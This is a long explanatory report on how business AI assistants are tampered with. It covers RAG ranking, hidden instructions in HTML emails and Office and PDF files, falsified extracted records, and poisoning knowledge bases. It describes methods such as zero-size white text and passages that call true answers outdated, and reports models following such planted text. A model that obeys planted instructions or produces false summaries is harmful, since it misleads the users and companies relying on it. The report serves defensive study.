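# How Tampering with Business AI Systems Alters Content and Spreads False Information

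## How a business AI system builds an answer and where it can be altered

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies connect these models to their email, files and databases and use them for office work such as summarising reports, copying figures from invoices into a ledger, comparing suppliers and drafting letters to customers. The model is one part of an AI pipeline, the chain of inputs, instructions, searches and model calls that turns a business request into an output. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to any part of that pipeline. It can make an assistant misreport a genuine document, and someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice.

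### One request, from question to file

A manager at a fictional company types "summarise fourth-quarter sales" into the company's AI assistant. The true figure is $4.2 million, down 6% from the year before, mostly because one large customer left over late deliveries.

The manager's three words are a small part of what the model receives. The software puts a system prompt in front of them, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to act as a sales analyst, keep answers short and name its sources. If the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, the software also adds notes from it, such as that this manager covers the northern region and likes figures in dollars. Then it searches the company's documents and adds the passages that look most relevant, perhaps a page of the quarterly report, part of a spreadsheet and an email from the finance department. It joins all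 of this into one long text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model answers using only this text and what it learned in training.

Usually, the manager saves the answer as a file or the assistant writes it straight into a customer record. It then becomes a company document like any other, and a later search may retrieve it.

When a user enters a prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, Copilot adds material from the organisation's data, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the program. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists the sources as emails, files, chats, meetings, sales records, the public web and anything the user attaches. Copilot can draw only on company data that the signed-in user already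 has permission to see. This rule limits who can see confidential material, but it doesn't limit who can write the material Copilot uses. If a stranger emails a manager, the manager has permission to read the email, so Copilot may use it.

### How the search picks its passages

The search step is usually some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store, called the knowledge base, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. Most of the work in RAG happens before the user asks a question.

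The software first splits every document into chunks, because the models that process them can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Microsoft's *Common retrieval augmented generation (RAG) techniques explained* (2025) gives the limit for one such model as 8,191 tokens, or around 6,000 words. A token is a text fragment of about four characters. Chunks can follow paragraphs and sections, or they can overlap, which helps to preserve context where they meet. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that places the chunk near others with similar meanings. For example, the vector for "dog" is close to those for "canine" and the German "Hund". The system stores these vectors in an index.

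When the request arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the system finds the chunk vectors *d* most similar to it. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which approaches 1 as their directions align. Many systems also run an ordinary keyword search and merge the two rankings. One method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a chunk a score of 1 / (*k* + its rank) for each list, where *k* is a fixed constant, and adds the scores, so a chunk ranked high on both lists rises to the top. A second model may then re-rank the candidates against the question. Only the top-ranked chunks, perhaps three, ten or fifty of them, go into the prompt.

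In newer systems, a language model plans the search by splitting a complex question into several narrower ones. Microsoft calls this agentic retrieval and recommends it for new RAG systems. The manager's request might become separate searches for revenue, lost customers and the previous year's results.

These calculations measure how closely a passage matches a question, not whether it is true, so a forged quarterly report matches "fourth-quarter sales" about as well as the real one. Because so few passages get through, a forgery near the top of the ranking can also push out a genuine passage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that RAG lets an operator change what a system knows without retraining the model. An attacker can do the same,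 and according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), need not alter the model or the prompt that the user sees.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An assistant that works as intended can still give a false answer if it uses a false document, because the model reports what the document contains. Another kind of tampering depends on a weakness in the model itself.

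The system prompt, the request and the retrieved passages reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Labels and formatting may mark where an email begins and ends, and training can make a model favour the operator's instructions. But the labels are also tokens, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from treating a sentence in the email as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a company that uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in content it reads, such as an email or file. The attacker doesn't need to log in to the assistant,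 whereas in a direct injection the attacker types the request.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions planted in the text it reads, may never have a complete cure, unlike SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database cannot run that text. A language model does not separate instructions from other text in this way, because it only predicts the next token.

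The meaning of a sentence also depends on what the user asked the assistant to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." That line is content to describe if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate order if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that examines only the line therefore lacks the information it needs to distinguish the two cases.

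Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for the underlying problem, in which someone misuses a trusted program that has more rights than they do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for their debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's.

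The company assistant is in a similar position because it works with the manager's access to sales data but also takes in text from people without that access. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", tokens that identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics and receive another from the user for the output. David C argues that language models are *inherently* confusable and that companies should plan for the risk that remains. For actions such as sending money, something like Hardy's remedy still helps, since ordinary software can withhold the permission. It does much less for a summary, because the manager has authorised the summary and the harm is in its wording.

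### Integrity, and what does not count as tampering

US law, as quoted in NIST's *information security* glossary entry, defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality as preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure, and availability as timely and reliable access. Copying the sales report breaches its confidentiality, while changing 4.2 to 5.1 breaches its integrity, even if nothing is disclosed. A company's figures can therefore become wrong while its encryption and access lists work perfectly.

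*Integrity* has a second meaning in AI security. For stored data, NIST's *integrity* entry includes the property that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attacker forcing a system to perform contrary to its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. This kind of violation can occur even when the data is unaltered. For example, an outsider's email with a planted instruction has integrity as data because it arrived exactly as its author wrote it, and the sales report beside it may be unaltered too. A checksum, a short code used to detect changes to a file, would show no change in either, but the system's summary of them could still be false.

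Wrong answers can also arise without tampering. A model may misread a table or invent a figure. A document may contain a typing error or be out of date; Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers if a user points it at an earlier version of a file. Vassilev and colleagues write about attacks and do not cover inaccuracy caused by design and implementation flaws. On the manager's screen, "$5.1 million" looks the same whatever produced it. Asking again is a weak test, because a model's mistake may disappear on the second attempt, while a forged report is likely to produce the same false number each time, and that consistency looks like confirmation. Tampering differs from these other causes in that somebody chose the error, and may have chosen one that a busy reader would find plausible.

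### Four forms of alteration

The simplest alteration is a false value, such as $5.1 million in place of $4.2 million. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice for $500 that contains a planted instruction to report $50. They call this content-only manipulation. The assistant performs no action beyond the summary the user requested, so a safeguard that checks only the assistant's actions does not detect the false value.

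Omitting a fact can do as much damage as altering a number. The summary correctly reports the 6% fall but leaves out the customer who left over late deliveries. Omissions are hard to detect because the summary contains no suspicious sentence to check, so the manager would have to read the sources to learn that something is missing.

In a slanted recommendation, planted text distorts the assistant's judgement. When the manager asks which haulage firm should take over deliveries, the assistant favours the one promoted in the planted text, perhaps citing only true facts in that firm's favour. False attribution credits a claim to the wrong source, as when a summary presents a forecast from a supplier's brochure as the finance department's own. This gives the claim authority its real author lacks, and can send anyone who later tries to check it to the wrong source.

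These forms combine easily. Vassilev and colleagues report that indirect prompt injection can make a system summarize incorrectly, hide sources, give answers the attacker specified and recommend fraudulent products.

### Six places to tamper

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by capability, meaning what the attacker can control. *Resource control* is the ability to modify documents, web pages or other material the model takes in while running. *Training data control* is the ability to insert or change examples the model learns from, and *model control* is the ability to change its internal parameters. *Query access* is only the ability to send the model requests. The table applies these terms to the sales assistant's pipeline.

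| Tampering point | What the attacker must be able to write to | Whose answers change | How long the change lasts | Closest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | An email, attachment, shared file or web page that the assistant will process | Users whose requests bring in that item | One answer, or as long as the item stays within reach | Resource control |
| Knowledge base | The document store, or a source that feeds it | Anyone whose question retrieves the false passage | Until someone removes the document and updates the index | Resource control |
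| Generated documents | A saved summary or record, or any earlier input that shapes it | People who open the file, and users whose later searches find it | Until someone corrects every copy, even if the original source is gone | Resource control |
| Memory | The assistant's stored notes, directly or through content that causes it to save one | Usually one user; everyone, if users share the memory | Across conversations, until someone deletes the note | Resource control |
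| System prompt | The operator's settings, or the template or code that supplies them | Everyone who uses that assistant | Until the operator restores the prompt | No exact match |
| Model | Training data, or the model's own files | Users of every product that runs on the model, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears | Until someone replaces or repairs the model | Training data control or model control |

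NIST's terms fit only loosely in places. Query access lets a user try to override a system prompt from the chat window, which is different from editing the prompt where the operator stores it. The taxonomy's index of attacks also has no separate entries for memory or generated documents. NIST's notes on the document list an error on one page of that index, to be corrected in a future version.

The places lower in the table tend to be harder to access, but tampering with them tends to affect more people. Anybody who knows the manager's address can send an email, which may spoil one summary. Rewriting the system prompt requires access to the operator's settings, but it can affect every employee at once. The order isn't strict, since a knowledge base that takes in customer reviews or a public wiki is nearly as open as an inbox, and a single user's memory affects fewer people than a popular shared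 folder.

An alteration can also move from one row to another and become more trusted as it does. The manager's assistant copies a false figure from an outside email into a summary, the manager saves the summary, and the company's search engine indexes it as an internal document. Chang and colleagues describe the same hazard with memory. Once an assistant has stored a malicious rule, the rule may later return to the context as trusted guidance despite its untrusted source. A safeguard that restricts only outside content would then let the rule through. Researchers have studied attacks on stored knowledge far more than ways to protect it. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of the 64 attack studies in their survey mainly target stored knowledge before any search begins, while only 4 of the 56 defence studies work mainly on keeping that knowledge sound.

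## Hidden text that changes summaries and extracted records

If an attacker plants an instruction in an email, such as one telling the assistant to misstate an invoice, the employee may read it and become suspicious. Attackers avoid this by hiding the instruction where the software will process it but the employee won't see it.

### How invisible text reaches the model

Most business emails and web pages use HTML, a format that combines text with instructions for displaying it. Those instructions can make a sentence white on a white background, set its font size to zero or make it fully transparent. A mail program applies these instructions, so the reader doesn't see the sentence. An AI summariser often doesn't apply them. It extracts the text from the HTML, or sends the HTML itself to the model, so the model receives the hidden sentence along with the visible text. The text itself may not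 show which parts were hidden.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have a more complicated version of the same weakness. Each file is a compressed folder of smaller files, some holding text and others holding rules for displaying it. A program called an extractor turns the folder into plain text for the model, and extractors differ in which rules they follow. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) planted unique marker words in places that can hold text, then searched for them in the output of ten widely used extractors. In 19 kinds of location, at least one extractor passed on text that a reader can't see in the normal view, such as hidden Word text, hidden spreadsheet rows, speaker notes and image descriptions. In 12 others, at least one extractor dropped text that the reader can see, such as footers, footnotes and text boxes.

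A PDF stores the shape of each character separately from the letter it stands for, which lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts. A forger can change the letter without changing the shape. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, show how a page can display "R" while the extractor returns "A", or display "SAFE" while it returns "FRAUD". Everything on such a page is visible, so a filter that looks for hidden text finds nothing to remove.

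Hidden content is also common in legitimate files. Li examined 2,229 real files from a research collection and national open-data portals, and found speaker notes in 71% of the presentations and hidden text in 7% of the Word documents. A company that blocked every file with hidden content would block much of its own work.

### Forcepoint's email test

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint measured how a hidden passage can change an email summary. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the small summariser that the company built for the test in an isolated account. An add-in for Microsoft Outlook sent each message to a script, which joined the headers and body into one prompt and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The add-in then displayed the reply. The system prompt told the model only that it was an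 email summariser and should summarise the email.

Gibney prepared two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook, but one contained a hidden passage in white text with a font size of zero. Outlook displayed 537 characters, while the script sent 1,009 to the model, so the reader could not see 472 of them. The passage was a fake notice to the summariser. It called the visible text a superseded draft, presented other facts as the authoritative record, and instructed the model to mention neither the notice nor the draft. The only trace on the screen was some extra white space above the sign-off, which an attacker could easily remove.

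Gibney first chose four details to look for in the summaries, two from the visible email and two from the hidden passage. Each email then went through the summariser ten times.

| Detail in the summary | Where it came from | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amount of EUR 46,200 | Hidden passage | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | Hidden passage | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
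| The name Diego Siciliani | Visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A deadline of 21 August 2026 | Visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false invoice amount was more than five times the real one. A mix of the two sets of facts might have made a reader suspicious, but none of the altered summaries contained one, and none mentioned a notice or a draft. The passage therefore caused both false values and omissions, and the summaries gave the reader no reason to open the email and check.

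Outlook's editor strips hidden styling from pasted text, but Gibney bypassed the editor by sending the message from a program. The styling survived delivery and display.

The test was deliberately narrow. It used one email and one model, with the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, set to 0. At that setting a model gives almost the same reply every time, so the ten altered runs are closer to one observation repeated than to ten separate ones. They show that the effect was stable for this email, but give little evidence of how often a different email would work. The summariser also had no safeguards, such as removing invisible text or marking the email as untrusted, and Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The passage was both invisible and worded as an instruction, and the test did not try either feature alone.

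### Hidden claims that give no orders

Li's experiments help to separate the two because none of the files contains an instruction. One file is a compliance report in Word with a hidden sentence claiming a SOC 2 Type II certification, which companies use to show customers that an outside auditor has examined their security controls. In October 2026, Li uploaded the report ten times to each of four chat assistants and asked for a summary. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot repeated the false claim in all ten trials without noting anything odd, while ChatGPT never repeated it.

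That difference probably comes more from the software around the model than from the model itself. In a second experiment, Li bypassed the products and gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. All three gave the false answer in every trial but answered correctly when the text came from a clean file. Results also varied between products from the same company. Across five kinds of manipulated file, Li misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 24%. Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts, whereas a standard extractor would have returned only the text.

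A hidden fragment can be as short as two letters. In another of Li's files, the reader sees the word "authorized" in an audit finding, but the extractor joins it to a hidden "un" placed just before it. Gemini and Copilot returned the opposite of the visible finding in all ten trials, and Claude did so in nine.

Some of the files contain no hidden content. One spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 with a display format that divides it by a thousand, so Excel shows $1,000. Accountants use the same format to present figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested passed on the stored number, and this file misled all four chat assistants in every trial. In the direct test, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items and found that they matched, because the extractor had passed on the items' stored values too.

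Liu and Ming got similar results with PDFs. In March 2026 they tested seven commercial AI services with 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text. Every service repeated the false content for at least 12 of the 25, and the most exposed did so for 21. They counted a mismatch as successful if it worked even once in ten trials, but most of the successful ones worked at least eight times. They also ran 1,260 trials in which they removed only the manipulation, and none produced the false content. Reading the page as an image avoids many of these mismatches, though not always reliably. One web service was safe with short PDFs but exposed with longer ones, possibly because it switched to text extraction to handle the length.

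So a false claim can enter a summary without an instruction. Gibney's email was still a harder case than Li's compliance report. The visible part of the report mentioned no certification, so the hidden claim contradicted nothing, whereas the false amount in the email had to replace a real amount that the model could also read. The model may have chosen the false amount because of the story about a superseded draft. If so, the instruction was important in that case.

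### Warnings in Gemini and Copilot summaries

The technique was already known when Forcepoint ran its test. In July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a flaw that a researcher had reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for reports of AI security flaws. Hidden text in an email, disguised as a message from an administrator, made Google's Gemini add a warning to its summary that the reader's Gmail password had been compromised and that they should call a phone number. TechSpot reported that Google was adding several layers of defence, and TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reported that Google had seen no evidence of real attackers using the method.

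Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes the security company's tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. The researchers started with a short email containing an obvious planted instruction. Copilot detected it and refused to write a summary. When they surrounded the instruction with more ordinary business text, the result depended on where the user asked for the summary.

With these longer emails, the Summarize button at the top of an Outlook message produced some normal summaries and others that contained fragments of the planted text. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook usually ignored or refused the instruction, although with some email programs it complied. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, was the most likely to follow it, writing a normal summary and then adding the attacker's text at the end. Permiso gives no success rates, so this ranking is a tester's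 impression and could change with a different set of emails. Because all three tools are called Copilot, employees are unlikely to know about the differences and may switch to whichever one gives an answer.

In the main demonstration, the added text was a security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw, who argues that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but don't extend that distrust to an assistant's summary. The argument is plausible but rests on general experience of phishing. The tests measured what Copilot wrote, and no readers took part.

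In a second demonstration, the planted instruction caused Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put their content in the link, so that clicking it would send that content to the attacker.

Permiso reported all this to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. By Permiso's account, Microsoft traced part of the problem to how some programs displayed content and handled links, and finished distributing fixes on 11 March. Microsoft published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133, its number in the international catalogue of known software flaws. GCVE (2026), a public database of such flaws, lists 20 affected products, nearly all phone and tablet apps. It classes the flaw as information disclosure and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality and low impact on integrity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation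 that month.

Those ratings suit the leaked Teams messages better than the false alert. The alert may be the greater danger to a company that acts on its summaries, and changing how Copilot handles links would not by itself stop planted text from altering a summary. Li tested Copilot seven months after the fix, and the hidden certification claim appeared in its summaries every time. Hidden text could evidently still reach the summaries, but this doesn't mean the fix failed, since Li used a plain claim in a Word file and Permiso had used instructions in emails.

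### Hidden instructions in web pages

The email tests involved very few messages. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, used a larger set of web pages, including blogs, product listings, news articles and privacy policies. They made two versions of each page, one clean and one with a hidden instruction. They gave two open models, which anyone can download, the page's full HTML and its visible text, and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

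The hidden instruction changed 41 of 140 summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and 22 of 140 by Google's Gemma 9B (15.7%). Verma and Yadav judged each case by reading the summary. All the successes came from four of the eight hiding places they tried: description tags, comments in the page's code, transparent text and hidden scripts. Instructions in image descriptions and labels for screen readers changed no summaries, even though the models received those too.

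These percentages count changed summaries, and a changed summary may still be accurate. In the study's main example, the hidden instruction made the model describe a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate, but the substance stayed more or less intact. Verma and Yadav mention that some summaries misrepresented facts but don't count them separately, so the rate of false summaries could be well below 29%. They also report that the summaries of clean and altered pages overlapped only moderately in wording and meaning. They don't report how much two summaries of the same clean page would differ, which makes the overlap hard to interpret. The models received raw HTML, so the results apply mainly to products that also give the model raw HTML.

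### False values in structured records

Companies also use models to fill in records. A model reads a supplier's document and writes the price, hazard class or inspection result into fixed fields that other software then uses. A person may notice that an altered summary looks odd, but a purchasing system will accept any price in the right format.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested this at Purdue University with six industrial tasks:

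- converting a product datasheet into a standard digital description
- summarising chemical hazards from a safety data sheet
- writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting prices and terms from suppliers' bids
- writing quality-control reports from inspectors' notes
- assigning customs codes from shipping documents

The study tested five types of planted instruction, placed either somewhere in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The models received the documents as plain text, so the study covers only what happens after a planted instruction has made it through text extraction.

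The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The table shows the range of success rates across the six tasks, averaged over all five models, and the results for the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

| Planted instruction | What it asked for | Success across the six tasks | Success with the Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Ignore part of the task and do something else | 36% to 58% | 0% |
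| Suppress | Leave out a fact that belongs in the record | 27% to 78% | 5% |
| Falsify | Replace a true value with a false one | 74% to 97% | 45% |
| Break the schema | Use different fields from the required ones | 61% to 71% | 1% |
| Exfiltrate | Disclose information that the record should leave out | 61% to 71% | 2% |

Falsification was the most successful type of attack in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. It succeeded in every trial with OpenAI's GPT-4o, although that model resisted overrides 70% of the time. The Claude model rejected nearly everything else but accepted 45% of the false values. A company that tested the Claude model only with crude override commands would have found no successful attacks and could have wrongly concluded that its records were safe.

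The overall rate of 65.1% depends heavily on which models were tested. Three of the five were small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), and attacks on them succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for the Claude model, an average of about 33%. Even GPT-4o is much older than the models that Li tested in October 2026.

Instructions in the source document succeeded in 57.0% of trials, and instructions in the prompt succeeded in 73.2%. Watson and colleagues suggest that text at the end of the prompt may have more influence because it is closest to where the model starts writing, but they did not test this. The 57.0% rate is the relevant one for a dishonest supplier, which controls only its own bid. An attacker would need access to the software that assembles the prompt to add a line to it, or would have to trick an employee into pasting the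 line in.

The study has several limitations. The models themselves wrote the source documents from templates, one document per model for each task. The researchers edited these for realism, but real bids and inspection notes are messier. The researchers also did not check whether the records were accurate without tampering, so they cannot compare the harm from tampering to the harm from the models' ordinary errors.

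A program scored the results by searching the records for marker text, such as a phrase or value that appeared only in the planted instruction. This method is quick and consistent, but it can count a warning as a successful attack. In one procurement trial, the Claude model entered the correct price of $11,040 and added a note that the document contained a suspicious instruction to change it to $0.01. A search of the whole record for the false price would count this as a successful attack, so the 45% may include some correct records. In another trial, the warning itself caused harm, because the model copied a confidential reference number into the record when flagging it as out of place.

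The paper is also inconsistent about which Claude model it tested. Its list of models includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but its results refer to Claude Sonnet 5, so the 45% can't safely be assigned to either version. The paper reports 3,000 trials, but five types of instruction in three variants each, at two locations, for six tasks, five documents and five models, would make 4,500.

### Why false corrections succeed

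Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification may succeed because a note saying that one value is wrong and needs changing looks like the requests that users of these models make every day, whereas an order to ignore earlier instructions openly conflicts with the task.

Their results fit this idea but can't confirm it, because the five types of instruction differ in what they require as well as in how ordinary they sound. A false price fits into the existing price field. An override required putting a foreign phrase into the record, and a schema break required adding or changing fields even though the required format explicitly prohibited extra ones. Falsification may have succeeded simply because it required the smallest change.

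A fairer test would keep the attacker's goal the same and vary only the wording. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) did this with 20 office scenarios and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The results point the other way, with a plain note succeeding in 25% of trials, a message that claimed authority or urgency in 60%, and one that assigned the model a new role in 75%. Rashidi compared each wording only with the authority version, using Fisher's exact test, and found no statistically significant difference. The same test would show a significant difference between the plain note (5 of 20) and the new role (15 of 20), with *p* ≈ 0.004.

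However, a request can be plainly worded without being plausible. Rashidi's plain notes asked the model to take an extra action, such as sending data to an unfamiliar address, that had little to do with what the user wanted, whereas correcting an invoice is part of processing it. Two other papers suggest that this closeness to the task matters. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes matched cases in which a model rejected an order to abandon its task but carried out a planted step that looked like a check needed to finish it. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), people trying to mislead models often used a short, ordinary invoice with the attacker's request at the bottom. This approach worked on Claude Opus 4.7, where more elaborate claims of authority often failed. Both papers present these as examples and warn against generalizing from them.

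Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in two of the experiments. Rashidi's messages, full of words like "override", failed against it in all 100 trials, while Gibney's understated notice about a superseded draft succeeded every time. This is what the explanation would predict, but the experiments are not closely comparable. Rashidi's messages called for actions such as sending emails or deleting files, whereas Gibney's notice only changed a summary. In some of Rashidi's trials, the model also finished without opening the altered material.

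Ordinary wording also helps an attack get past detectors, which are separate programs that scan text for planted instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a harmlessly worded instruction on one detector, ProtectAI-v2, which scores text on a scale where 1 means a certain attack. The average score was 0.523 when the instruction appeared alone and 0.070 when it appeared inside an ordinary document. Neutral padding of the same length raised the score, so the drop was caused by the surrounding document rather than the extra length.

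Li's results suggest a simpler explanation for at least some false values. Li's files contained no requests, but the models still reported the false certification and the inflated total because the extracted text contained them. The "ordinary request" explanation is needed only where the true value is also present and the model has to choose between the two, as in Gibney's email. Measuring how much the request adds would require testing two versions of the same bid, one that gives the false price as a bare figure and one that gives the same price as a correction, with the true price visible in both. Neither Gibney nor Watson and colleagues ran that comparison.

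Training a model to ignore commands in documents may help against false corrections, but it can't help against a false figure that comes with no command. Watson and colleagues recommend checking extracted values against more than one source, which could catch both. For example, an assistant can compare a price with an earlier quotation, or a specification with the company's files. The false value will stand out unless someone has tampered with those files too.

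## False documents in the sources an assistant searches

Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or changing documents so that a RAG system gives false answers. For example, an attacker who can add documents to a company's knowledge base can make a supplier's false price match the company's own files.

In the email and PDF attacks, the user had already chosen the altered file, so its text was sure to reach the model. But a document in a knowledge base reaches the model only if the search selects it, and the attacker usually can't see what else the knowledge base contains.

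### The retrieval and generation conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. It must rank among the top *k* results for the question, where *k* is the number of passages the system gives the model (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's false answer (the generation condition). They test the generation condition with the planted passage as the model's only source, reasoning that a passage that misleads the model alone is more likely to mislead it alongside other passages.

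The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the user's question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. A convincing false report may share few words with the question and so rank below a genuine one.

Suppose the manager asks for fourth-quarter sales and the system gives the model the top three passages. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector here has two numbers and a length of about 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product. The question's vector is (0.60, 0.80).

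| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96 |
| Finance department's email | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| Sales spreadsheet | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Forged note containing only the false figure | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| The same note with the question copied at the top | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 |

The first version of the note ranks fourth, so the model never receives it. Copying the question into the note moves its vector towards the question's and raises the note to third place, which pushes out the spreadsheet. The model now receives two genuine passages and a forged one. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the ranking works the same way.

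### Five planted passages per question

PoisonedRAG is also the name of the attack that Zou and colleagues built on these conditions. The attacker chooses *M* target questions and, for each question *Q*ᵢ, a false answer *R*ᵢ. The aim is to find a set of planted passages, Γ, that maximises

(1 / *M*) Σᵢ **1**[LLM(*Q*ᵢ, *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ]

*D* is the genuine document store, *D* ∪ Γ is the store after planting, and *E* selects the top *k* passages for the question. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions that receive the false answer.

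Solving this exactly would require access to the store, the search system and the model, which an outsider rarely has. Zou and colleagues instead joined two pieces of text, one for each condition. For the false claim, they asked GPT-4 to write about 30 words supporting the false answer, checked that those words alone misled a model, and tried again if they didn't. This took one to three attempts on average. To get the passage retrieved, they put the target question in front of the claim so that the passage would closely resemble the question. They also tuned the opening words for an attacker who has a copy of the embedding model, but this brought no consistent improvement.

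They tested the attack on three public collections of questions and documents: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million passages from web pages). From each collection they took 100 questions with short factual answers, planted five passages per question and set *k* to 5. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

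Their comparisons show why both conditions are necessary. When the planted passages contained only the question, they took all five places for every Natural Questions item, but only 3% of the answers were the attacker's. When the passages contained only the false claim, they took about half of the places and succeeded for 69% of the questions. The copied question wasn't needed on HotpotQA, where the false claims alone took nearly every place and all 100 attacks succeeded.

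These results come from a severe case, because five planted passages can fill all five places. On Natural Questions they filled 96% of the places, so the model had almost no genuine text to compare them with. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports separate counts for one and five planted passages, without any defence. With one, a judging model classified the answer as endorsing the false claim for 35 of 100 HotpotQA questions and 42 of 100 Natural Questions items. With five, the counts rose to 77 and 59. Yet in most of the successful cases, a single planted passage was enough to reproduce the false answer, so the extra passages may simply give the attacker more chances of including one that works.

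### One planted passage per question

Five near-identical passages on one question are also easier to notice than one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the attacker to a single passage per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the passage also starts with the target question. It then describes the true answer as an error from outdated sources and presents the false answer as the latest finding. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage in more natural sentences so that the false claim can also affect related questions.

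Gibney's hidden email notice similarly described the visible text as a superseded draft. Dismissing the other text helps an attacker who has only one passage, because the model will probably also receive genuine passages and have to choose between those and the attacker's.

Zhang and colleagues used the same three full-size stores, with 100 questions from each and *k* set to 5. CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of the questions, depending on the store, the version of the attack and which of four GPT models wrote the answer. PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, succeeded for 52% to 83%. CorruptRAG's effect doesn't depend on particular words, since removing "outdated" or "latest" from the passage lowered the success rate by at most six percentage points. The passage also contains no command, and a detector that looked for explicit instructions caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections on Natural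 Questions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages.

*ToxicRAG*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a story instead of simply dismissing the accepted answer. The planted document acknowledges that answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. For example, it might claim that a film archive found contracts showing that a different actor played the part. If the story doesn't mislead a test model on its own, a language model revises it up to twice.

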